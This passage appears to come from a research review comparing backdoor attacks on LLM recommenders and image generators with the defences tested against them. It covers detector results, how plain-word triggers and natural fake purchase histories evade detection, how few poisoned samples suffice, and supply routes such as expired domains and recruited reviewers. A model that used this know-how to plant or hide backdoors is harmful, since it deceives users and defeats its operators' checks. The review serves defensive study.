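| Chain-of-Scrutiny | 100% | 41.7% | 100% | 44.2% | 99.7% | 46.0% |
| Full paraphrasing | 4.5% | 30.1% | 2.2% | 27.1% | 5.4% | 33.4% |
| P-Scanner | 0% | 41.0% | 0% | 42.1% | 0% | 41.8% |

Random deletion damages almost every title but usually misses the trigger. If a title has 15 characters including the trigger, three deletions have a 20% chance of removing it. This roughly fits the results, in which the attack still succeeded 74% to 83% of the time.

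The safety instruction had almost no effect. Ning and colleagues suggest that the poisoned model does not process the trigger as a disturbance. This is plausible, since the model was trained to associate the trigger with the right answer. Chain-of-Scrutiny did no better, probably because a general language model has little information about a particular user's taste and almost any film can seem a reasonable suggestion.

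STRIP helps because the backdoor makes the recommendation independent of the user's history. If someone's romantic films are replaced by war films, an ordinary recommendation should change, but a marked item should stay on top. STRIP measures how much the answers vary by their entropy:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of disturbed histories for which the recommender picks item $i$. Suppose the program tries ten disturbed histories. If the recommender picks the marked item every time, the entropy is 0. If it picks three items five, three and two times, the entropy is 1.03. Ning and colleagues set the threshold at 0.4, so STRIP would flag the first case but not the second.

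By this reasoning, STRIP should have worked better than it did. BadRec's trigger works with nearly every real history, so it should also work with nearly every disturbed one, which is the pattern STRIP is designed to detect. Yet with STRIP in place, the attack still succeeded 85.1% of the time on ML1M. Ning and colleagues do not explain this, but they blame fixed thresholds for the unstable results of ONION and the paraphrase test, and STRIP may have the same problem.

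Full paraphrasing stops most of these attacks because the rewording drops or alters the trigger. But it also changes the clean titles, which the recommender needs in order to recognise the items. On LastFM, the number of correct answers fell from 61 to 34.

### What the combined score hides

Ning and colleagues rank the defences by a score that combines both goals:

$$\text{Score}=\frac{\max(0,\Delta_{\text{attack}})-\max(0,\Delta_{\text{hit}})+1}{2}$$

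$\Delta_{\text{attack}}$ is the fall in attack success and $\Delta_{\text{hit}}$ is the fall in hit rate. A perfect defence scores 1, and a defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. For P-Scanner on STEAM, attack success falls by 0.9949 and the hit rate by 0.0207, so the score is (0.9949 − 0.0207 + 1)/2, or 0.987.

On LastFM the score is still 0.949, although the hit rate falls from 0.504 to 0.410. The recommender gives 50 right answers instead of 61, a loss of nearly a fifth. The score hardly reflects this loss because attack success can fall by almost 1, while the hit rate can fall by at most 0.504. A defence that emptied every candidate pool would stop all attacks and give no right answers, yet it would score 0.744 on LastFM, slightly above STRIP's 0.742.

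The score also gives equal weight to a point of attack success and a point of hit rate. A shop would rarely weight them equally, because the attack matters only when a list contains a marked item, while a lower hit rate affects all customers. If one list in 1,000 contains a marked item, the LastFM figures imply that P-Scanner would prevent about one manipulated recommendation per 1,000 lists and lose about 94 good ones.

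Some of the loss on LastFM could be due to chance, since it had only about 122 test cases. But STEAM had about ten times as many, and P-Scanner still reduced the hit rate there by 2.1 to 3.7 points in all six comparisons. The hit rate probably fell because the scanner removes clean items, some of which are the right answer. Band names often contain invented words and odd spellings, which a scanner trained on Netflix titles could mistake for triggers. Ning and colleagues do not report the false-positive rate, so this explanation cannot be checked directly.

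False positives were reportedly a serious problem for a general language model without the special training. When this model scanned STEAM, with the trigger word at the end of the title, the hit rate dropped to 10.7%.

### Ordinary words as triggers

P-Scanner's perfect results are for a foreign letter in a mostly English title. With the other two triggers, again at the end of the title, attack success after each of the three strongest defences was:

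| Trigger | Data | STRIP | Full paraphrasing | P-Scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word ("Ethereal") | LastFM | 55.7% | 42.9% | 51.7% |
| Word | ML1M | 82.1% | 61.8% | 31.9% |
| Word | STEAM | 74.0% | 77.5% | 25.0% |
| Sentence ("Dreams dance in moonlight's embrace") | LastFM | 41.0% | 38.2% | 8.2% |
| Sentence | ML1M | 81.9% | 13.5% | 8.5% |
| Sentence | STEAM | 44.6% | 32.6% | 4.4% |

The word trigger still worked a quarter to a half of the time despite P-Scanner. On LastFM, STRIP scored slightly higher than P-Scanner, 0.717 against 0.711, because it lowered the hit rate less. The trigger word, "Ethereal", could easily be part of a real title, so the scanner has little basis for flagging it. A paraphrasing model is also less likely to remove a meaningful word than a stray letter, which may be why full paraphrasing did so much worse against this trigger.

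Training the scanner on invented triggers clearly improved its defence against word and sentence triggers. When it was trained only on random tokens, attacks using the word trigger still succeeded 75% to 84% of the time, and those using the sentence trigger 48% to 66%. Random tokens were enough to defend against the single-letter trigger.

Because P-Scanner was trained on Netflix titles and tested on other data, it could not succeed by memorising titles. But the training and test triggers were of the same three broad types (characters, words and sentences), and the instruction P-Scanner receives names these types. The tests also used only one trigger of each type, so a different word might have given quite different results. Three triggers are too few to support Ning and colleagues' claim that their defence is universal.

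### Fluent titles and attackers who adapt

A seller could choose a trigger that looks like normal product information, such as a colour or edition name. Li and colleagues used similarly natural phrases in their McDonald's attack, but they placed them in questions to a chat model rather than in item titles.

The closest trial with reworded titles is in *GuardAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). In the attacks it studies, a seller edits a product's text so that an untampered recommender ranks the product higher. These attacks are not backdoors, but the defender's task is similar because the defender has to tell edited titles from genuine ones.

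GuardAgent uses a language model that follows written rules. During training, the model receives pairs of texts, one honest and one edited, and has to pick the edited one. After every three mistakes, it compares the failed pairs and revises its rules. When it checks a new title, it also receives the three most similar examples from training.

Yang and colleagues tested it on musical instruments from Amazon and businesses from Yelp, with six ways of editing titles. These included typos, synonyms, added praise and complete rewriting by a chatbot. The results were:

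| Detector | Amazon: edited titles found | Amazon: false-positive rate | Yelp: edited titles found | Yelp: false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (how unlikely the text is) | 2% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Language model without examples | 32% | 2% | 17% | 0% |
| Small language model trained on examples | 60% | 8% | 64% | 4% |
| GuardAgent | 88% | 3% | 68% | 1% |

The perplexity test looks for odd text, much as ONION does, and it detected almost nothing. The small trained model, the nearest equivalent of P-Scanner, missed more than a third of the edited titles. GuardAgent performed worst on edits that replace single words. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the variety in titles, which makes many synonyms look plausible, especially in business names.

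Even at a false-positive rate of 3%, the detector would flag about 320 honest titles if it checked all 10,620 items in the Amazon data.

A backdoor trigger could be harder to find than these edits. The edits have to use persuasive text to influence a recommender that has no backdoor, and GuardAgent's rules check for signs of persuasion, such as exaggerated praise. A trigger doesn't have to be persuasive, because the attacker has already trained the model to respond to it.

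Yang and colleagues also tested GuardAgent on an attack that was not in the training data, and it detected every case. But the published example of this attack is obvious, because it contains rows of exclamation marks and an order to ignore previous instructions.

Neither study included an attacker who knew how the detector worked and chose the text to evade it. No such test of P-Scanner was found elsewhere. The 2026 survey *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* still lists backdoor protection and defences that adapt to new attacks as future work.

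### Looking for invented purchase histories

AlignPoison's trigger is a purchase, not text, so a title scanner can't detect it. The defender can instead look for the fake users who planted the connection between the trigger and the target.

Zhang and colleagues tested Fraudulent Action Propagation, an older detector of fake accounts, as a defence. It links users to the items in their histories, then spreads suspicion from a few suspicious users to their items, and from those items to other users. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of the real users.

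The detector found between 0.0% and 1.2% of the fake users, depending on the data, the poisoning rate and the method of linking users to items. Picking 1% of the accounts at random would have found about 1% of the fake ones, so the detector was no better than chance.

One possible reason is that the fake histories look ordinary. Each contains at most two items before the trigger and the target, and the method favours widely recommended items, which connect the fake users to many real ones. The choice of initial suspects may also matter. Zhang and colleagues chose five by features such as their activity and the rarity of their items, without knowing whether any were fake. A shop that had already confirmed a few fake accounts could start with those and might do better.

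The second detector examines the recommender's hidden states. It averages the last layer's numbers over a history to get a vector $h$, then measures how far $h$ is from the average $\mu$ of the clean histories:

$$D(h)=\sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ adjusts for directions in which clean histories vary a lot anyway. A shift of 2 counts for less where the standard deviation is 4 than where it is 0.5. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues also tested the detector on a cruder attack that fills the fake histories with very popular items:

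| Data | AUC for the cruder attack | AUC for AlignPoison |
|---|---|---|
| Office | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Industrial | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| MicroLens | 0.94 | 0.71 |

An AUC of 0.71 is better than guessing but not very useful in practice. If the distances of real and fake histories followed normal distributions with the same spread, the detector would find only about 6% of the fake ones at a false-positive rate of 1%. In a set of 10,000 histories, 100 of them fake, it would flag about six fakes and 99 real histories. For the cruder attack on MicroLens, it would find about 45 of the 100 fakes.

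The test also leaves out the most suspicious part of each fake history, the obscure target item, because Zhang and colleagues gave the detector only the items up to and including the trigger. The attack adds many appearances of the target, all directly after the same best-seller, so a simpler check might work better. A shop could list obscure items that sell almost only after one other product and inspect the accounts responsible. This might also flag legitimate accessories, and Zhang and colleagues did not test it. They concentrated on the attack and left a systematic study of defences to others.

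### Tests for poisoned language models in general

A shop could also test the finished recommender for a backdoor, as it would any other language model. For *ToxScreen*, the broadest recent study of such tests, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained about 800 backdoored models, based on six language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors made the models answer harmful requests, label dangerous messages as safe, or write negatively, either in general or about one person.

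The defender has the model's weights and knows which bad behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean copy of the model. A shop that buys a recommender and worries about unfair promotion is in a similar position. Hughes and colleagues did not test recommenders, so what follows about recommenders is an inference.

The most successful method was trial and error, which adds each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 prompts and counts how often the bad behaviour appears. It ranked the real trigger first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. Methods that use the model's gradients to construct a trigger never recovered the real one, and instead found general-purpose strings that also caused bad behaviour.

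The trial favoured the defender because Hughes and colleagues added the real trigger to the list of candidates and placed each candidate where the trigger had been in training. In some models, many harmless tokens also caused the bad behaviour. One safety classifier mislabelled 97% of the random candidates, so even a first-place ranking for the trigger was uninformative in that model.

A shop could check for a BadRec backdoor by adding each candidate trigger to an item title and counting how often the recommender picks that item. A real trigger should be easy to spot, because an untampered LLaRA rarely picks the marked item and a backdoored one nearly always does. This would help most with triggers like "Ethereal", which P-Scanner often misses. Testing 24,000 candidates on 150 lists each would take 3.6 million recommendations, but the shop would only have to do it once per model. The search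 would probably miss a trigger that is a whole sentence, unless one of its words was enough to activate the backdoor.

AlignPoison is more like the backdoor in which the model writes negatively about one person whenever a prompt mentions them. Hughes and colleagues consider that backdoor the hardest to detect in their collection, because the trigger is ordinary content and not an inserted string. A shop has an advantage because it can list its best-sellers. It could add each one to the end of many customer histories and look for obscure items that suddenly rise in the recommendations. It would still need the purchase records to decide which of these connections come from real customers.

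Hughes and colleagues also found a way to separate planted triggers from other harmful strings. They measured how strongly the input affects the weights' influence on a behaviour such as refusal, then checked how much each candidate string reduced this effect. Planted triggers usually reduced it more than other strings did. The measurement requires a known direction in the model's internal representations that corresponds to the behaviour, as there is for refusal. There may be no such direction for a recommender's promotion of any item that carries a mark.

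## Comparative tests and evidence from outside the laboratory

For most of these attacks and defences, the researchers who developed them also ran the tests and chose the triggers, models and settings. Tests by other groups often give lower scores. Even a reliable score from a balanced test is weak evidence of how a method would perform in a service where triggers are rare, or of whether an attacker could plant the backdoor.

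### The BackdoorDM benchmark

*BackdoorDM*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, is the broadest comparison for image generators. It runs nine attacks and four defences in a common framework. Seven of the attacks are BadDiffusion, TrojDiff, VillanDiffusion, BadT2I, EvilEdit, the encoder attack from *Rickrolling the Artist* and the personalisation attack of Huang and colleagues. The other two are InviBackdoor, which puts an invisible trigger in the starting noise, and BiBadDiff, which adds a patch to the picture.

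The benchmark describes all of them with one loss:

$$L=\alpha L_{\text{prompt}}+\beta L_{\text{noise}}+\gamma L_{\text{normal}}$$

The first term rewards the target when the trigger is in the prompt, and the second does so when the trigger is in the starting noise. The third keeps the output for ordinary inputs close to that of a clean model. BadDiffusion has an $\alpha$ of 0 because it uses no prompt, while EvilEdit has a $\beta$ of 0 and gives the other two terms equal weight. The formula describes each attack's goal, not its method. EvilEdit, for instance, calculates new cross-attention matrices directly, so it never compares finished pictures.

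*BackdoorDM* also sorts the attacks by what the trigger does to the picture:

| Target type | Effect of the trigger | Attacks tested |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed image | The model always generates the same picture | BadDiffusion, TrojDiff, InviBackdoor, VillanDiffusion |
| Patch | A pattern appears on the requested picture | BadT2I, BiBadDiff |
| Replaced object | One object takes the place of another | Encoder attack, BadT2I, personalisation, EvilEdit |
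| Added object | An extra object appears | Adapted versions of existing attacks, such as EvilEdit and BadT2I |
| Style | The picture has a different style | Encoder attack, BadT2I |

The researchers needed a way to judge all these targets. Zhai and colleagues had trained three separate classifiers for BadT2I, a slow process that has to be repeated for each new target. Wang and colleagues had used an existing image classifier for EvilEdit, but its labels are often finer or coarser than the attacker's target. Neither method measured whether the rest of the picture still matched the prompt.

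The February 2025 version of the benchmark used GPT-4o as the judge. In one example, the prompt describes a furry cat in an orange suitcase, and the trigger should make the picture black and white. For a picture without the trigger, GPT-4o answers five questions, such as whether there is a cat and whether it is in the suitcase. If four of the five details are correct, the accuracy is 80%. For a triggered picture, GPT-4o first checks whether it is black and white, which determines the attack success rate. It then answers the same questions about the cat and the suitcase, except the one about the colour orange. The share of these details that are still correct is the preservation success rate.

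This last measure distinguishes between attacks that can have the same ordinary success rate. If the trigger is meant to turn a dog on a beach into a cat, a portrait of a cat in an armchair counts as a success under the ordinary rate, but the user would notice at once that the beach is missing.

EvilEdit did much worse in the benchmark than in its own paper. Its success rate was 37.1% or 61.1%, depending on the judge, compared with a best case of 100% in the original tests. In the Backdoor Sentinel tests, the rate was 46.8%. The choice of judge explains part of the range but not the fall from 100% to 37.1%, since both figures come from image classifiers. Some fall is expected because the 100% was a best case, and some pairs of trigger and target are probably easier to link than others.

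The four defences in the benchmark are Elijah and TERD for triggers in the noise, and T2IShield and the rewording method of Chew and colleagues for triggers in the prompt. In the February results, T2IShield's repair reduced both the attack's success and the model's accuracy on ordinary prompts to zero, with no explanation given. The loss of accuracy may reflect a problem with the settings or the implementation. Even so, a user who applies a published repair to a new model should check afterwards that the model still produces the right pictures for ordinary prompts.

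*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), presented at the same conference, is a similar benchmark for language models. It covers open-ended text generation, so it does not fill the gap for recommenders, where attacks are measured by how far an item rises in a ranking. The results for BadRec and AlignPoison still come from the groups that designed them.

### T2IShield and UFID in other researchers' tests

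Researchers have retested detectors more often than attacks, because each new detection paper compares its method with older ones. These comparisons are not independent, since the researchers who run them want their own method to perform best.

Li and colleagues ran four older detectors of triggered prompts for comparison with their own, NDDL. STEDF came closest to NDDL. With 1,000 harmless and 1,000 triggered prompts for each attack on Stable Diffusion v1.5, the accuracies of the other three were:

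| Attack | UFID | T2IShield | NaviT2I |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I | 71.5% | 84.8% | 96.3% |
| EvilEdit | 62.5% | 85.3% | 94.8% |
| MasqLoRA | 68.1% | 81.3% | 91.3% |
| Encoder attack | 62.0% | 85.5% | 88.0% |
| STEBA | 52.7% | 73.3% | 79.8% |

T2IShield's own paper reported an F1 score of 88.9%. F1 and accuracy are about the same if a detector misses triggers about as often as it raises false alarms, so the two figures are roughly comparable. By that comparison, T2IShield lost about three points on the encoder attack, which its designers had also used, and about 15 on STEBA, which appeared two years after T2IShield. STEBA was also the hardest attack for the other three older detectors.

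T2IShield's search for the trigger word also worked fairly well when retested. It had an F1 score of 86.4% in its own paper. In the new tests, it found every trigger token in 86.8% of prompts with a one-token trigger and 73.8% of prompts with a whole-sentence trigger.

A second comparison, by Li and colleagues for their detector BlackMirror, was far less favourable to T2IShield. They report its precision, the share of flagged prompts that really contained a trigger:

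| Attack | T2IShield's precision |
|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion (fixed image) | 88.6% |
| Encoder attack (object) | 74.2% |
| BadT2I (object) | 73.3% |
| Personalisation (object) | 68.8% |
| EvilEdit (object) | 42.9% |
| Encoder attack (style) | 40.0% |
| BadT2I (patch) | 28.6% |
| BadT2I (style) | 11.1% |

The two highest figures are for the attacks that T2IShield's designers had used. The average over all eight attacks is 53.4%, little better than random flagging when half the prompts contain a trigger.

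The results for EvilEdit conflict. On a test with equal numbers of harmless and triggered prompts, a detector with 85.3% accuracy must have a precision of at least 77%. The same detector, with the same settings and the same kind of prompts, could not have a precision of 42.9% on a similar test. The small numbers in the BlackMirror tests may partly explain the conflict. Precisions of 42.9% (three in seven) and 11.1% (one in nine) could each come from fewer than ten alarms.

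UFID relies on the assumption that a trigger makes pictures unusually alike. In the BlackMirror paper, Li and colleagues compared pictures from variants of triggered prompts and found that this was true when the backdoor produced a fixed image, but not when it replaced an object. This fits UFID's poor score of 62.5% on EvilEdit, but not its better score on BadT2I, which, like EvilEdit, does not normally replace the whole picture.

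UFID's accuracy fell to 42.2% when Li and colleagues tested it against the encoder attack on Stable Diffusion v3.5. This is below the 50% expected from guessing, and with 2,000 prompts the standard error would be about 1.1 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The cause may be that newer models follow prompts more closely, so variants of a harmless prompt also produce similar pictures, but the researchers did not test this. NaviT2I's accuracy on the same model was 83.8%.

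### Settings, thresholds and choice of attacks

A detector's threshold can determine its score, and a threshold that suits one model or set of prompts may be wrong for another. The result of T2IShield's stronger test also depends on which attacks it was trained on.

Li and colleagues report the AUC in the NDDL paper because it is supposed to remove the effect of the threshold, but their AUC values are oddly close to the accuracies. T2IShield, for example, had an accuracy of 84.8% on BadT2I and an AUC of 84.6%. If the scores of harmless and triggered prompts followed normal distributions with the same spread, an accuracy of 84.8% at the best threshold would correspond to an AUC of about 93%. In all 25 comparisons on Stable Diffusion v1.5, the two numbers differ by at most 1.1 points. They would be this close if the researchers had calculated the AUC from the detectors' final yes-or-no decisions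 instead of their scores. In that case, a badly chosen threshold would lower both numbers, and the comparison could understate how well the older methods separate harmless from triggered prompts.

The designers of a new method can also tune its settings on the attacks they test it against. Li and colleagues used BadT2I, one of the attacks in their main test, to compare window lengths and three stages of the 50 denoising steps. NDDL worked best on the middle stage, steps 16 to 30. A defender who had never seen a triggered prompt could not choose settings this way. The tuning may not matter much, because NDDL also did well on the other four attacks, but a fair comparison would require tuning the older detectors just as carefully.

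Averages can also mislead when they cover different sets of attacks. The BlackMirror paper gives an average precision of 92.2% for GrainPS, a detector that looks for mismatches between a word's meaning and its effect on attention, and 53.4% for T2IShield. The GrainPS average covers only four of the eight attacks, and T2IShield averages 68.6% on those four.

In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) took backdoor detectors that had scored well on standard benchmarks and tested them on language models in which the backdoor had been planted with more or less intensive training than usual. Both changes made the backdoors harder to detect. A benchmark that includes only backdoors planted with the default training recipe can therefore make a detector look more reliable than it is.

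Attacks can also lose their effect in new settings. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested published attacks on language models with the same hardware and evaluation method. Attacks that edit the weights were less effective on modern open models than on earlier ones. Another attack plants a trigger in one language that should also work in others. Its designers had reported nearly perfect results on larger models, but it failed completely on models with one to four billion parameters. Attacks did not become steadily more or less effective as model size increased.

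The results from these models are a reason for caution about AlignPoison, even though the models were not recommenders. Zhang and colleagues tested AlignPoison only on language models with one to two billion parameters, and a larger recommender could be easier or harder to poison.

### Ten triggered prompts in a million

Suppose an image service receives a million prompts, ten of which contain a trigger. A detector that finds every trigger but wrongly flags 2% of harmless prompts would raise about 20,000 false alarms along with the ten real ones.

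The chance that a flagged prompt contains a trigger is

$$P(\text{trigger}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{q\,d}{q\,d+(1-q)\,f}$$

where $q$ is the share of prompts with a trigger, $d$ is the share of triggers that the detector finds and $f$ is the false-positive rate. With $q=0.00001$, $d=1$ and $f=0.02$, the chance is 1 in about 2,000. In a test where half the prompts contain a trigger, the same detector would be right in 98% of its alarms.

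For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000. The published tests are too small to show a rate that low. If a detector raises no false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), which would mean 3,000 false alarms in a million prompts. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms.

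The service could send flagged prompts to a second detector such as BlackMirror, which detected 95.4% of triggered prompts on average, with a false-positive rate of 15.1%. If its errors were independent of the first detector's, it would still flag about 3,000 of the 20,000 false alarms and nine or ten of the triggered prompts. It would need five extra images per flagged prompt, or 100,000 in total, compared with five million for checking every prompt. The two detectors would probably share some errors, because a strangely worded prompt can cause mistakes in both.

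Grouping the alarms by the word that seems responsible, which NaviT2I, T2IShield and NDDL also identify, could help more. If ten alarms from different users all point to the same invisible character, an investigator has good reason to start there. Grouping works less well for a trigger such as "cool car", since false alarms may also share common words.

A service does not have to block every prompt it flags. It can quietly generate the picture again with a second model, which causes little disruption, whereas refusing the requests annoys 20,000 customers.

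### Poisoned pictures and documents from the web

In their survey of fine-tuning, Li and colleagues list four kinds of access an attacker might have: adding training data, changing the weights, distributing an adapter and uploading data to a fine-tuning service. They note that most attacks in the literature assume the attacker can add training data.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed one way an attacker can get pictures into training data. Large picture collections such as LAION-400M are lists of web addresses and captions, and everyone who uses the list downloads the pictures again. Some of the web domains have since expired, so an attacker can buy them and put different pictures at the old addresses. The researchers estimated that in 2022 an attacker could have replaced 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 pictures, for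 $60.

Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on pictures from a larger list by the same organisation, so this route is relevant. But someone who buys an old domain controls only the pictures, because the list already contains the captions, and BadT2I's patch attack also needs its trigger in the captions. An attacker could look for old addresses whose captions already contain a phrase like "cool car", but would be unlikely to find many with an invisible character. Developers can also discard changed pictures if they store a digital fingerprint of each original.

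Nobody in these experiments planted a backdoor in a large image generator this way. The text-to-image attacks fine-tune a finished model, where a few examples have much more effect. Dai and colleagues, who designed one of these attacks, report a success rate above 90% on several text-to-image models with only ten carefully made poisoned samples and hardly any loss of quality on ordinary prompts. They also report that the attack withstands existing defences.

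The number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted a backdoor that made them produce gibberish when a trigger appeared. About 250 poisoned documents were enough for each model, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

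If the same held for recommenders, a poisoning rate of 1% in a small experiment would overstate the share of poisoned data an attacker needs in a large shop. This is more plausible for BadRec than for AlignPoison. BadRec's trigger is a rare letter that hardly ever occurs in real titles, so little in the clean data contradicts what the model learns from the fake users. AlignPoison's trigger is a best-seller, so real purchases dilute the fake ones. Suppose 20 fake customers buy a certain clamp directly after a caliper. If 500 real customers have also bought the caliper and then a different item, the clamp follows the caliper in 3.8% of cases. With 50,000 real customers, the share falls to 0.04%, so the attacker would need more fake customers as the shop grows.

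Souly and colleagues did not test image generators or recommenders, and making a model write gibberish is simpler than making it draw a particular object or promote a particular product.

### Model files and software packages

Briglia and colleagues argue that attacks on training are often impractical for modern image-and-text models because they require control over large-scale training. This is true of training from scratch, but not of methods such as EvilEdit and BadBlocks, which alter a finished model with little computation. An attacker using these methods still has to get people to use the altered model, but so does the attacker in Briglia and colleagues' own scenario.

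There is good evidence that attackers upload harmful files to public repositories. In 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face in *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*. The title uses "backdoor" in a different sense, to mean code that can give an attacker control of the victim's computer. Some older file formats can contain such code, which runs as soon as the victim loads the model. The attack needs no trigger in a prompt and does not have to change the model's pictures or answers.

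These files show that people use this route, but not that anyone has used it to distribute a model with a hidden response to a trigger. The usual remedy, a newer file format called safetensors, does not prevent this. It stores only numbers, so loading a file cannot start a program, but EvilEdit and BadT2I create their backdoors by changing only those numbers.

Briglia and colleagues cite the compromise of LiteLLM, a software library that gives programs a common way to call different language models, to show that attackers can tamper with a trusted component and reach everyone who reuses it. The incident supports the step in their own scenario where a victim runs altered code from a trusted source. It is weaker support for an attack like MasqLoRA, where the user has to choose an unfamiliar adapter, although Li and colleagues point out in their fine-tuning survey that people routinely share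 adapters on open platforms. LiteLLM is also neither an image generator nor a recommender, so the incident is not evidence of how well a trigger would work in one.

### Fake customers

AlignPoison and BadRec both depend on fake users, which online shops have had to deal with for years. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) studied sellers who recruited reviewers for about 1,500 Amazon products through private Facebook groups. The reviewer typically buys the product, writes a favourable review and then gets a refund from the seller.

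This arrangement produces genuine purchase records from real people's accounts, which is close to what AlignPoison requires. The seller would only have to ask each recruit to buy the best-seller and then the promoted product. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the experiment on short videos used at most about 190 fake histories, and an organised group of sellers could probably recruit that many people. The main obstacle is scale, since a large shop has far more data than the experiment did. Shops also look for coordinated buying, which a refund paid outside the shop does not hide.

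BadRec also needs unusual titles in the training data. Sellers write their own titles, so recruited buyers could supply the rest of what the attack needs. But the sellers in the study wanted better ratings, and nothing in the study suggests that they were trying to plant a trigger in a recommender.

### Backdoors in deployed systems

In all these experiments, researchers planted the backdoors themselves. None of the experiments documents a confirmed case of an outsider planting a trigger in a deployed image generator or recommender.

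This is weak evidence that such cases do not exist. Users who do not know the trigger will rarely see the target, and those who activate it by accident will probably blame an ordinary fault. Even an operator who suspects an attack would have trouble distinguishing it from a natural association or real demand.

To confirm a backdoor, an investigator would need the model, an input that reproduces the behaviour and some record of how the model acquired it. Outsiders cannot inspect the weights or purchase histories of a commercial service. The operator can, but may prefer to retrain the model and say nothing, and retraining might remove the evidence from the model. Malicious program code is easier to find than an unknown trigger in a model's weights, because a scanner can look for instructions that open a network connection or start another program, and no equally simple search exists for triggers.

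Attacks of this kind may also be rare, because attackers have other options. A seller who wants more sales can buy advertisements or fake reviews, which work on the current recommender without any retraining. An attacker who can get a victim to run a malicious file may be able to steal passwords from the computer immediately. A hidden trigger is more useful to someone who wants the effect to stay unnoticed for a long time or to work only for people who know the secret, such as the engineer in the BadRec example who sells the trigger to retailers.
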